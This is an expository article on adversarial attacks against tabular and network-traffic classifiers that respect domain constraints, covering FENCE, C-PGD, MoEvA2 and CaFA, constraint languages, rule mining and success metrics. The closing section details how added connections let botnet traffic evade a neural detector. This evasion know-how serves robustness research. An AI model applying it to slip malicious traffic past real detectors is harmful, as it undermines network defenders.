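# Feasible adversarial examples under feature constraints: FENCE, C-PGD and evolutionary attacks on tabular and network data

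## Adversarial examples when features depend on one another

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. Much of the early research dealt with images, where an attacker can change any pixel a little and still have a picture. Banks, network operators and web filters often run models on tables instead, where each row describes a loan request, a stretch of network traffic or a web page, and each column, called a feature, holds one of its properties. These features depend on one another. For example, a loan's monthly instalment depends on its amount, interest rate and term, and an average depends on a total and a count. An attack that ignores these dependencies tends to produce a row that no real loan or web page could produce. A feasible adversarial example fools the model and also satisfies the domain's constraints.

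*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and found the literature fragmented, largely because researchers tend to stay within one application, such as intrusion detection or credit scoring.

### Classifiers, gradients and distances

A classifier takes a vector of numbers $x$ and returns a class, such as "malicious" or "benign". A neural network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss $\ell(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and in use. The attacker leaves $\theta$ unchanged and adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $x$ to increase the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x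 \ell$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each feature, so the attacker can use it to choose the direction of $\delta$.

Without a limit on $\delta$, the attack would be trivial because the attacker could swap the malicious web page for a harmless one, so definitions cap the size of $\delta$ at a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three commonly used measures of size. The L0 norm counts the features that changed, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any feature. An attack that adds 0.3 to one feature and 0.4 to another has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of 0.5 and an L∞ size of 0.4.

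For images, these norms are a rough proxy for what a person would notice. They fit tables less well because the columns have different units, so a change of 1 is negligible in a loan amount but large in an interest rate. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaFA* that even after rescaling, a cap on L2 or L∞ lets the attacker change many features, while a cap on L0 lets the attacker change a few features as much as their ranges allow. Their attack divides each numeric change by the range of its feature, caps the largest result, and then tries to reduce the number of altered features. But no norm can determine whether a change should affect the decision. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from employed to unemployed. The change has an L0 size of 1, but the application now describes a riskier borrower, and a bank would be right to refuse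 the loan.

### Two attacks from image research

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack under a fixed budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

At each iteration the attack moves every feature by a step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the resulting point is farther than $\varepsilon$ from the original input, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves it back within that distance. Under the L∞ norm, the projection clips each feature separately. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ gives the older fast gradient sign method.

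Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better examples. Their evidence came from two image datasets, where the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ was the entire allowed set and projecting onto it was easy.

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the budget, they look for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

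$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_i+\delta_i\le 1\ \text{for every } i.$$

The function $f$ is at or below zero exactly when the network assigns class $t$. One of the best versions tested is $f(x')=\max\big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x')-Z_t(x'),\,0\big)$, where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. It measures how far the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target's. The constant $c$ weighs misclassification against distance. If $c$ is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the search favors reaching the target class over keeping the distance small. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest $c$ that still works.

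That formula's only validity rule is that each pixel value must lie between 0 and 1. Real pixels must also be whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner rounded the values at the end and, where rounding spoiled an attack, used a greedy search that changed one pixel at a time. That search never failed in their experiments. Unlike the columns of a loan file, pixels can be rounded independently of one another.

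### What the attacker knows

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both need gradients, so they assume white-box access, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. Under grey-box access, the attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps the architecture or the training data. Under black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, but can still query the model repeatedly and adjust the input based on the outputs. The attacker can also train a surrogate model and attack that instead, relying on the resulting examples also fooling the target.

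Tabular attacks also involve knowledge of the rules that relate features to one another. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) compared ten scenarios with different attackers. An attacker with a surrogate model and a training set from the same distribution did not need to know the target's architecture or training data. However, the study found that knowing the relationships between features was essential for producing valid examples.

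### The attack problem with domain constraints

The classifier's input is a vector $x=\varphi(o)$, where the feature mapping $\varphi$ computes the features of a real object $o$, such as a loan request or network traffic. The real objects make up the problem space, and the vectors make up the feature space. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) observe that any real object meets certain natural conditions, which they express in feature space as a set $\Omega$ of domain constraints. Every vector that $\varphi$ computes from a real object satisfies all of these constraints. However, a vector can satisfy them even if nobody can build an object with those features, so feasibility is a weaker condition than realizability.

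Given an input $x$ with correct class $y$ and a classifier $H$, the attacker looks for a $\delta$ with

$$H(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\models\Omega,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies". Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, put the budget and the constraints together as the definition of an allowed perturbation, and they count among the constraints the rule that some features cannot change at all. The features that the attacker can change are the mutable ones.

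A loan makes the difficulty concrete. The credit dataset of Simonetto and colleagues contains the amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$, the term $T$ in months and the instalment $I$, and the annuity formula ties them together:

$$I = A\,\frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T-1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. Suppose an attack follows the gradient and raises the loan amount to 10,500 without changing the other columns. The instalment should now be 348.75, so the recorded one is 16.61 too low.

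The budget does not prevent this. If loan amounts span 40,000 and the bank rescales every column to between 0 and 1, the extra 500 becomes a change of 0.0125, which is within the L2 distance of 0.2 allowed in the 2021 experiments on credit data. The bank can still catch the record with one line of arithmetic. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes a deployment with a monitoring system that quarantines any input that violates a constraint.

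The attacker could restore the equation by raising the instalment to 348.75, cutting the rate to about 0.72% a month, or stretching the term to about 38.2 months. If the lender fixes the rate and terms come in whole months, the attacker can only change the instalment, and it must change by a specific amount. PGD has no way to find that amount. Its sign step shifts every rescaled column by the same $\alpha$, so the loan amount and the instalment stay consistent only if the gradient has the same sign for both and the ranges of the two columns happen to be in the right ratio. Clipping to the budget afterwards does not restore the equation, because valid loans lie on a thin surface inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and almost any unguided step leaves that surface.

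### A published failure

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on a network that classifies internet domains as malicious or benign from 89 features, which a company had extracted from its web proxy logs. At an L2 distance of 20 the attack changed the label of 98% of the malicious domains. One of the resulting vectors describes a domain that a single host contacts:

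| Feature | Original | After the attack | Value that consistency requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts contacting the domain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Connections in total | 15 | 233.56 | 233.56 |
| Average connections per host | 15 | 59.94 | 233.56 |
| Bytes received per byte sent, average | 8.27 | 204.01 | 204.01 |
| Bytes received per byte sent, maximum | 8.27 | 240.02 | 204.01 |
| Bytes received per byte sent, minimum | 8.27 | 119.12 | 204.01 |

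One host made all 233.56 connections, so the average per host must also be 233.56. An average of 59.94 would require about 3.9 hosts. The byte ratios are inconsistent for the same reason, since the average, maximum and minimum must be equal when there is only one host. The column of consistent values still has a total of 233.56 connections, which is not a whole number, so repairing one set of rules does not guarantee that the others hold.

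Ben-Tov and colleagues give another example, a perturbed phishing web page on which 100% of the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. This is impossible because an empty link doesn't lead anywhere. The same feature vector also has a value of 0.5 for whether the page uses a certain email function, which can only be yes or no.

### Measuring success

The 98% above is a misclassification rate: the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified example within the budget, whether or not the example obeys $\Omega$. The constraint satisfaction rate is the share for which it finds an example within the budget that obeys $\Omega$, whether or not the classifier errs. The valid success rate demands that one and the same example pass every test:

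$$\text{valid success rate}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X:\ H(x+\delta_x)\neq y,\ \|\delta_x\|_p\le\varepsilon,\ x+\delta_x\models\Omega\}\big|}{|X|},$$

where $X$ is the set of attacked inputs and $\delta_x$ the perturbation found for $x$.

The valid success rate cannot be calculated from the other two rates. When Simonetto and colleagues tested C-PGD, their constraint-aware version of PGD, on a credit-scoring network in 2021, it satisfied the constraints for 61.68% of inputs and caused misclassification for 22.03%. It did both at once for 9.85%, less than the 13.6% expected if the two were independent. Requiring a single example to do both matters particularly with an evolutionary attack such as their MoEvA2, which returns a population of candidates for each input, because one candidate may satisfy the constraints while a different one causes misclassification.

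The misclassification rate of an attack that ignores constraints can overstate or understate a model's vulnerability. In the same experiments, ordinary PGD reached a misclassification rate of 100% on a network for detecting botnet traffic, but none of its examples satisfied the constraints. Calling the model defenceless because of that rate would mean relying on traffic records that cannot exist. On the credit network, PGD caused only 22.20% of inputs to be misclassified, again with no valid examples, whereas MoEvA2 achieved a valid success rate of 97.48%, so the PGD figure made the model look far safer than it was. A valid success rate of zero doesn't show that a model is safe either if the attack ignored the constraints. On the botnet network, where PGD found no valid examples, MoEvA2 found them for every attacked input.

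Many later studies report robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains under attack. In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues do not attack inputs that the model already misclassifies, and they count an invalid example as correctly classified because the attack has failed. Suppose a model recognises 900 of 1,000 malicious inputs and an attack fools it on 600 of those 900, but 500 of the 600 examples break a constraint. The robust accuracy is then 80%, because the model still classifies 800 of the 1,000 inputs correctly. It would be 30% if invalid examples counted as successful attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that robust accuracy equals one minus the attack success rate only when the attacker starts solely from inputs that the model classifies correctly. In this example, the valid success rate on such inputs is 100 out of 900, or 11%. This rate and the robust accuracy of 80%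 do not add up to 100% because the model had already missed 100 inputs before the attack.

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave that bound far too high. In the 2024 attack paper, a purely gradient-based attack left TabNet, a neural network designed for tables, at its full clean accuracy of 96.1% on botnet traffic. In *TabularBench*, published the same year, Simonetto and colleagues combined gradient and evolutionary search against the same type of network on the same task, and robust accuracy was 0%. For models with standard training, they also found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore constraints and robustness to attacks that respect them. Ranking such models by their robustness to unconstrained attacks therefore gives an engineer little help in choosing one that will withstand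 constrained attacks.

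## How domain rules are written down or learned

An attack can respect domain rules only if they are stated in a form a program can check. Domain experts can write the rules by hand, or an algorithm can extract them from past records. Both methods can miss real rules and add false ones, and the valid success rate depends on the list of rules as well as on the attack.

### Four kinds of constraint

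In their 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues distinguish immutability, bounds, types and relationships between features.

Immutability rules list the features that the attacker cannot change. Some never change, such as a patient's blood group. Others can change, but someone else controls them. In the credit data, for example, Simonetto and colleagues treat the 19 features that the lender sets as immutable. The list therefore depends on who the attacker is. A dishonest employee of the lender would face a shorter list than a borrower.

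Bounds are the lowest and highest values that a feature may take. For the credit data, Simonetto and colleagues used the extremes found in the training set, which gave 94 bounds for 47 features. This is convenient, but a real application for slightly more money than any in the training set would break such a bound. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) set tighter bounds, using the extremes within the class that the attacker starts from. For example, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server must keep its packet rate within the range observed in such floods. Otherwise the attack might fool the classifier by turning the flood into harmless traffic.

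A type rule specifies whether a feature is continuous, a whole number or a category. Neural networks often take categories as one-hot encodings, which replace the original column with one column for each category. The column for the category that applies holds 1 and the others hold 0. A small gradient step might turn (1, 0, 0) into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't represent any category. In a valid encoding, every column is 0 or 1 and the columns add up to 1.

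Relationships tie several features together. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. An attack can enforce the other kinds of rule with simple operations, such as leaving immutable features unchanged, clipping values to their bounds, rounding integer features and picking a single category. These operations don't help with relationships, where correcting one feature can break another rule that uses it.

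Relationships have also received the least attention. In the 2024 attack paper, Simonetto and colleagues compared their own attacks with eight earlier lines of work by other groups. Seven of the eight supported categorical features and four supported discrete numbers, but by their count none supported relationships. This understates the field's support for relationships because the comparison omits FENCE and the attack of Sheatsley and colleagues. The count also depends on what qualifies as a relationship, since Ben-Tov and colleagues credit one of the eight, an attack by Mathov and colleagues, with capturing relationships through an encoder trained on the data.

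The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues is broader, covering 61 attacks from 53 studies. From titles and abstracts, they judged that 23 of the studies examined whether adversarial examples could exist in realistic settings, making feasibility the most common practical theme. Thirteen of the 19 gradient-based attacks adapted image attacks, usually with a projection step or a penalty for broken constraints. Only 21 of the 61 attacks had public code, so other researchers cannot easily check how the rest handle domain rules.

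### A language for constraints

To avoid writing a new attack for every domain, Simonetto and colleagues defined a small language in 2021 for stating constraints. A constraint, written $\omega$, takes one of four forms, which are built from features $f$ and numeric expressions $\psi$:

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\psi_1\le\psi_2$ | One expression is at most as large as another. The signs $<$, $=$, $\neq$, $\ge$ and $>$ are also available. |
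| $f\in\{\psi_1,\dots,\psi_k\}$ | A feature has one of the listed values. |
| $\omega_1\wedge\omega_2$ | Both constraints hold ("and"). |
| $\omega_1\vee\omega_2$ | At least one of the two constraints holds ("or"). |

The simplest numeric expressions are a constant, the current value $f$ of a feature, and the value $x_i$ that a feature had in the original input. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two expressions gives another expression.

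One rule from the credit data requires that the term of a loan be 36 or 60 months and that the applicant's open accounts not exceed the total number of accounts:

$$\big((f_{\text{term}}=36)\vee(f_{\text{term}}=60)\big)\wedge\big(f_{\text{open}}\le f_{\text{total}}\big).$$

The first half could also be written $f_{\text{term}}\in\{36,60\}$. The 2024 version of the grammar drops this set notation, but equalities joined by "or" can still express the same constraint.

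The language has no "if", but "or" can replace it. In the phishing data, a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. As a formula, this becomes

$$(f_{\text{http}}\le 0)\vee(f_{\text{slash}}>0),$$

where the two features count how often each string occurs. An address with no "http" satisfies the left side, and any other address has to satisfy the right side.

Constraints can use the original value $x_i$ to limit how a feature changes. The equation $f=x_i$ freezes the feature, while the inequality $f\ge x_i$ lets it rise but not fall. The inequality suits the botnet data, where Simonetto and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot reduce the number of connections.

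The annuity formula for the monthly instalment contains a power, but the grammar has only the four basic operations. Since the term can only be 36 or 60 months, one can write the formula once for each term, replacing the power with repeated multiplication, and join the two versions with "or".

Once the rules are in this form, software can check any feature vector against them. It can also convert each formula into a penalty function, which is zero when the constraint holds and grows with the violation. An attack can then try to satisfy the constraint by reducing the penalty.

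### The datasets that recur in this research

Much of the evidence on these attacks comes from five datasets. LCLD contains Lending Club loans, and the classifier predicts whether the borrower will repay. CTU-13 contains normal and botnet traffic from a university network. The URL dataset contains legitimate and phishing web addresses. WiDS contains medical data on the survival of intensive-care patients. The malware dataset describes files in the portable executable (PE) format, which Windows programs use.

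| Dataset | Features | Mutable features | Relationships between features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (credit) | 47 | 28 | 10: 3 linear, 7 non-linear |
| CTU-13 (botnet) | 756 | 432 | 360: 326 linear, 34 non-linear |
| URL (phishing) | 63 | – | 14: 7 linear, 7 if-then |
| WiDS (intensive care) | – | – | 30 linear |
| Malware (PE files) | 24,222 | 24,134 | 7: 4 linear, 3 non-linear |

A linear constraint involves only sums of features multiplied by fixed numbers. The rule on open and total accounts is linear, while the instalment formula is not. This version of CTU-13 has so many features because Chernikova and Oprea, who prepared it, computed packet, byte and duration statistics separately for each commonly used port.

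The split for CTU-13 comes from the 2021 paper. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues describe all 360 of its constraints as linear. They also call all 14 URL constraints linear, although they had earlier listed seven of those as if-then rules. The difference may come from rewriting the constraints in linear form. A limit of 1,500 bytes per packet is non-linear when written as bytes divided by packets, but linear when written as bytes being at most 1,500 times the number of packets. Similarly, if no address contains "http" more than $M$ times, the if-then rule above is equivalent to $f_{\text{http}}\le M f_{\text{slash}}$ for whole-number counts. They may also be using "linear" more loosely in the 2024 paper. LCLD is the only one of the paper's four datasets that they describe as having non-linear constraints, so results on the other three are weak evidence that an attack can handle such constraints.

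The number of rules also reflects how thoroughly someone looked for them. The malware data has 24,222 features but only seven rules relating them, which Simonetto and colleagues derived from the original files and from files that an earlier malware attack had altered. One rule limits how many individual imports a file can list, given the total it declares. Seven rules are unlikely to capture all the structure of a Windows program, so an attack that satisfies them all has passed a much less demanding test than the number of features might suggest.

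### Learning rules by elimination

Writing rules by hand takes time and expertise. Sheatsley and colleagues instead learned them from data with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant. It starts with every clause it can form, goes through the records one at a time, and deletes any clause that a record violates. The remaining clauses become the rules. The method needs no examples of invalid records, which ordinary datasets don't contain.

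Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate this with network protocols. Remote login (SSH) runs only over the protocol TCP, time synchronisation (NTP) only over UDP, and name lookup (DNS) over either. Each clause requires the protocol to belong to some set or the service to belong to some other set. Leaving out empty sets and sets that contain every value, there are 12 possible clauses. Four records, one for each permitted combination, eliminate ten of them and leave

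$$(\text{protocol}=\text{TCP})\vee(\text{service}\in\{\text{DNS},\text{NTP}\}),$$

$$(\text{protocol}=\text{UDP})\vee(\text{service}\in\{\text{SSH},\text{DNS}\}).$$

Together these rule out SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, and allow everything else.

The learned rules depend heavily on how large the sets in a clause may be, which Sheatsley and colleagues control with a parameter $k$. They prove that if the sets may contain all values of a feature except one, the rules accept only the training records. This works in the protocol example because the four records happen to cover everything that is permitted, but in a real dataset the rules would reject every new record. At the other extreme, $k=1$ allows only one value per feature in each clause, and the rules accept as many records as possible.

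The experiments use $k=1$, a setting at which the algorithm learns no rules in the protocol example. Only six clauses are possible, and the four records eliminate all of them, so the algorithm permits SSH over UDP. With more features, some clauses survive, but each one is weak. For a dataset with ten features, a clause lists ten values and rejects a record only if the record differs from the list in all ten places.

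Sheatsley and colleagues learned 5,330 such clauses from NSL-KDD, an intrusion-detection dataset, and 1,995 from a phishing dataset. When they used only the training records, they got more clauses (5,874 and 2,143), because there were fewer records to contradict them. These clauses rejected 1.7% of the real test records in NSL-KDD and 0.45% in the phishing data.

Some of the learned rules match what a network engineer would write, such as the rule that a connection the receiver rejected must have carried zero bytes. Others reflect the habits of particular attackers. One such rule described how failed connections were spread across destinations, a pattern that came almost entirely from attacks that probe a network for information. A new probing tool could break that rule without doing anything impossible.

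The method also scales badly, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, though only linearly with the number of records. Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77% to 70%. They also grouped continuous values into ranges because clauses need discrete values. The 756 features of CTU-13 would be far too many for the method to handle.

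### Denial constraints

Database researchers have long used another kind of rule to find errors in tables. A denial constraint lists several comparisons between two records and forbids them all to be true at once. For the loans in the earlier example, with amount $A$, interest rate $r$, term $T$ and instalment $I$, one such rule might be

$$\neg\big(r=r'\ \wedge\ T=T'\ \wedge\ A>A'\ \wedge\ I\le I'\big),$$

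where $\neg$ means "not" and the primed values belong to a second loan. If two loans have the same rate and term, the larger one cannot have an equal or smaller instalment.

Suppose the second loan is the original one from that example, with an instalment of 332.14. The attack raised the amount from 10,000 to 10,500 and left the rest unchanged. All four comparisons are then true, so the altered record breaks the rule. However, if the attacker also raises the instalment to 333, the record passes, even though the correct instalment is 348.75. This is because the rule checks only that the instalment rises with the amount, not that it matches the formula.

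Ben-Tov and colleagues use FastADC to mine soft denial constraints, which may have some exceptions. They allow a violation rate of up to 1% for each rule. Valiant's algorithm, by contrast, deletes a clause as soon as one record breaks it, so a single mistyped row can remove a good rule. FastADC also works on raw numbers, without grouping them into ranges.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also had to restrict the rules to keep the running time manageable. The rules compare a feature only with the same feature in the other record, as in the loan example. Doubling every value in a column doesn't change the results of these comparisons, so the rules can express that two columns rise together, but not that open accounts never exceed total accounts. Ben-Tov and colleagues argue that comparisons across columns are mostly meaningless because the columns measure different things. That is true of age and income,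 but less so of counts and percentages that describe the same web page.

CaFA tests a new record by comparing it with records from the training set. The training record's values serve as constants in the rules, so the rules partly reflect the actual levels of each column. Checking every rule against every training record would be slow, so CaFA ranks the rules and keeps the best ones, along with the training records that fit each rule best. The ranking favours short rules that the data supports well and that real records rarely break. In most experiments, CaFA uses 5,000 rules with one training record each.

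### Soundness and completeness

A rule set is sound if it accepts only records that the domain allows, and complete if it accepts all such records. A set with no rules is complete, and a set that rejects everything is sound, so neither property is very useful on its own.

Nobody can check these definitions directly, because that would require a list of all possible records. Ben-Tov and colleagues estimate completeness as the share of real test records that satisfy all the mined rules. To estimate soundness, they start from a few hand-written "golden" rules that they assume are true. They take a real record that satisfies the mined rules, randomly change a value so that the record breaks a golden rule, and check whether the mined rules now reject it. They combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low if either measure is low.

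These are their results on a dataset of bank customers, in which the classifier predicts who will buy a product:

| Rule set | Number of rules | Completeness | Soundness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's constraints, $k=1$ | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% | 81.2% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3,500,000 | 14.4% | 100.0% | 25.2% |

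A hundred denial constraints do about as well as 51,000 of Valiant's clauses, and adding more denial constraints gives a much better balance. But Ben-Tov and colleagues could tune only the denial constraints, by varying their number and picking the set with the highest F1 score. They could run Valiant's algorithm only at $k=1$, its most permissive setting, because larger values take too long. The result is good evidence that denial constraints are more practical, but it does not establish that they are better than Valiant's clauses would be at a higher $k$.

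The soundness figures also depend on the golden rules, and the bank data has only four. Two of them are almost identical and true by definition, since a customer whom the bank had not contacted before cannot have a recorded outcome from an earlier campaign. Another requires students to be single and at most 35 years old. It holds for 99.8% of the records, but a married student of 40 is possible, and a mined rule set scores better for rejecting her. The figures therefore measure how well the mined rules reproduce patterns in this dataset, which is related to soundness but easier to achieve.

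### When rules are missing or too strict

If rules are missing, an attack gets credit for records that could not exist. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran CaFA on the bank data with rule sets of different sizes and measured the valid success rate against the set used in each attack. With the same model and attack method, CaFA succeeded on about 78% of inputs under a small rule set with an F1 score of 13%, but on about 30% under a set that scored 80%. In the phishing data, the success rate also fell as the rules improved. Valid success rates are therefore comparable only if researchers used the same rules.

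Sheatsley and colleagues deliberately chose loose rules to model the least constrained attacker, because a defender prepared for that attacker is also prepared for weaker ones. This is reasonable for a safety margin but less helpful for deciding how urgent a problem is, because the estimate includes attacks that nobody can carry out. Loose rules still exclude many examples. In their experiments, up to 82% of the examples from ordinary PGD broke even the $k=1$ constraints.

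Rules that are too strict cause the opposite error, which is more dangerous for a defender. They reject records that an attacker could produce, and each rejection counts as a success for the model in robust accuracy. In the extreme case, the set of 3.5 million denial constraints rejects 85.6% of genuine bank customers, so almost any model would look robust against attacks that had to satisfy it.

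The chosen set of 5,000 has a milder form of the same problem. Each rule has few exceptions, but a record must satisfy all 5,000, and about 12% of real customers break at least one. Some of the fall from 78% to 30% may therefore come from CaFA having to satisfy false rules, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the true ones.

Before running an attack, researchers can at least check whether the rules are too strict by testing them on real records not used to mine them. With their chosen settings, Ben-Tov and colleagues found that 95.4% of the phishing test records satisfied the rules, compared with 84.7% in a dataset for predicting people's incomes. Roughly one in seven real records in the income data would therefore count as infeasible before any attack.

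## How FENCE updates dependent features together

FENCE, which Chernikova and Oprea released in 2019 and published in a journal in 2022, follows the rules of a domain while it searches for an input that fools the classifier. It does this by changing dependent features in groups called families, such as all the statistics about traffic on one network port. Each family has a representative feature, such as the number of packets sent. The attack moves the representative along the gradient and then recomputes the rest of the family to match.

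### One iteration of the attack

The attacker starts from a malicious input $x^0$ and wants the classifier to label it benign. The attack needs a list of mutable features, a step size $\alpha$, an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ and an objective $G$, which gets smaller as the input gets closer to the benign class. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Compute the gradient of $G$ with respect to each mutable feature.
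2. Choose the feature with the largest gradient.
3. If that feature has no dependencies, subtract $\alpha$ times its gradient and project the result onto the ball of radius $\varepsilon$.
4. If it belongs to a family, apply the gradient step to the family's representative instead, and run an update function that recomputes the other members.
5. If the family update exceeds the budget, go back, halve the step and try again until the result fits.
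6. Remove the chosen feature from the list. Stop if the classifier now returns "benign", and otherwise begin the next iteration.

After a success, a final function converts the feature vector back into raw data, such as records of network connections.

Halving the step preserves the relationships within a family better than projection does. Suppose an update raises the bytes received from 100 to 400 and the bytes sent from 10 to 20, so the ratio rises from 10 to 20. Projection moves all the changed features back by the same proportion. Halfway back, the vector has 250 bytes received, 15 bytes sent and a ratio of 15, but the correct ratio is 16.7. FENCE avoids this mismatch by shortening the representative's step and recalculating the ratio. The mismatch can still arise in step 3, because the pseudocode projects the whole vector, including families that earlier iterations changed. An implementation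 could prevent this by shortening only the latest change.

Because of step 6, the attack chooses each feature at most once, but it can return to a family by choosing another member. For example, it might choose the total bytes on a port first and the maximum bytes later, and both choices would change the same representative.

### The Projected and Penalty objectives

Chernikova and Oprea tried two objectives. Both use $Z_1$, the classifier's logit for the malicious class, which is positive when the classifier labels an input malicious. The Projected attack lowers this logit as far as the budget allows:

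$$\min_{\delta}\ Z_1(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon,\quad x+\delta\in\mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible vectors. The Penalty attack adapts the Carlini-Wagner formula and also tries to keep the perturbation small:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2+c\,\max\big(0,\,Z_1(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+\delta\in\mathcal{F}.$$

The second term, weighted by $c$, is zero once the classifier labels the input benign. Despite its name, the Penalty attack does not penalize breaking domain constraints. Under both objectives, FENCE relies on the update functions to keep the vector in $\mathcal{F}$.

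### The update functions

FENCE supports these basic dependencies, and combinations of them:

| Dependency | Condition | Update |
|---|---|---|
| Range | $a\le x\le b$ | Clip $x$ to the interval. |
| Ratio | $a\le x/y\le b$ | Take a gradient step in $x$, then clip it to between $ay$ and $by$. |
| One-hot | Each $x_i$ is 0 or 1, and $\sum_i x_i=1$ | No steps published |
| Linear | $\sum_i w_ix_i=C$ | No steps published |
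| Non-linear | $x_i=x_j/x_k$ | Take a gradient step in $x_j$, hold $x_k$ fixed and recompute $x_i$. |
| Statistical | $x_{\min}\le x_{\text{avg}}\le x_{\max}$ | Recompute the average from the total and the count, then compare the new value with the minimum and maximum. |

The ratio rule covers the limit of 1,500 bytes per packet. A connection with 87 packets can carry at most 130,500 bytes, so if a gradient step would set the byte count to 140,000, the update function reduces it to 130,500. A combination can be a set of fractions that must add up to 1, such as the shares of a domain's connections that return text, images or video.

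The statistical update is easiest to follow with numbers. Chernikova and Oprea print an excerpt from a traffic log with connections of 67, 707 and 20,768 bytes, followed by one of 112,404 bytes that the attack added. The four connections use different ports, and the CTU-13 features don't include a mean, but suppose that they all belong to one port and that the classifier does read the mean:

| Feature | Before | After |
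|---|---|---|
| Connections | 3 | 4 |
| Total bytes | 21,542 | 133,946 |
| Minimum | 67 | 67 |
| Maximum | 20,768 | 112,404 |
| Mean | 7,180.67 | 33,486.5 |

The new value is larger than both the old minimum and the old maximum, so the minimum stays at 67 and the new value becomes the maximum. The mean is the new total divided by the new count. If the attack did not increase the count, the mean would be 44,648.67, which is impossible for four connections with this total.

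This update is correct when the attack adds a new item, but it can fail when an existing item grows. Suppose a single host contacts a domain and its ratio of received to sent bytes rises from 8 to 10. The average and the maximum become 10, but the update keeps the old minimum of 8. The result satisfies the condition in the table, even though all three values must be equal when there is only one host.

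The published pseudocode also differs from the description in the text. The ratio function clips the value and then overwrites it with the unclipped one. The family update halves the step without first undoing the previous attempt, so each retry moves the input farther away. The feature selection step picks the feature with the largest signed gradient, but an attacker who can only add traffic needs features with negative gradients, because increasing those lowers the malicious score. An implementation should follow the text on the first two points and probably use the gradient's absolute value for the third.

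### Evading a botnet detector

Chernikova and Oprea tested FENCE on three CTU-13 recordings of the Neris botnet. They trained a neural network on two and attacked traffic from the third. The classifier's 756 features summarise traffic in one-minute windows, and the 432 that an attacker can change describe sent traffic.

The attacker controls an infected computer inside the network and a server outside it. The attack only adds traffic, so that the botnet keeps working. When it selects a port, it adds a fixed number of connections there if the port allows them and the gradient points towards more connections. It then adjusts the number of packets in each connection and sets the bytes and duration within the ratio and range limits.

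The classifier recognised 397 of 407 malicious test examples, and FENCE reached a success rate of 99% at an L2 distance of 16. Distances are measured on rescaled features, because adding thousands of bytes would otherwise exceed the distance limit at once. Chernikova and Oprea also report the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious example higher than a random benign one. The AUC was 0.98 without an attack, 0.93 at a distance of 8, 0.77 at 10 and 0.12 at 12. An AUC of 0.12 means that the classifier usually ranks the altered botnet traffic as less suspicious than ordinary traffic.

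In one example, at a distance of 14, the attack added 12 connections on port 443, which carries encrypted web traffic. The log record for one of them has 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each, spread over 432.47 seconds. The packets are below the 1,500-byte limit. They are also about five seconds apart, so the monitoring software, which closes a connection after 30 seconds of idleness, would not close this one between packets. At distances above 10, every successful attack added at most 12 connections. This is partly because the attack is set to add a fixed number of connections per port and needs only one port at distances above 12.

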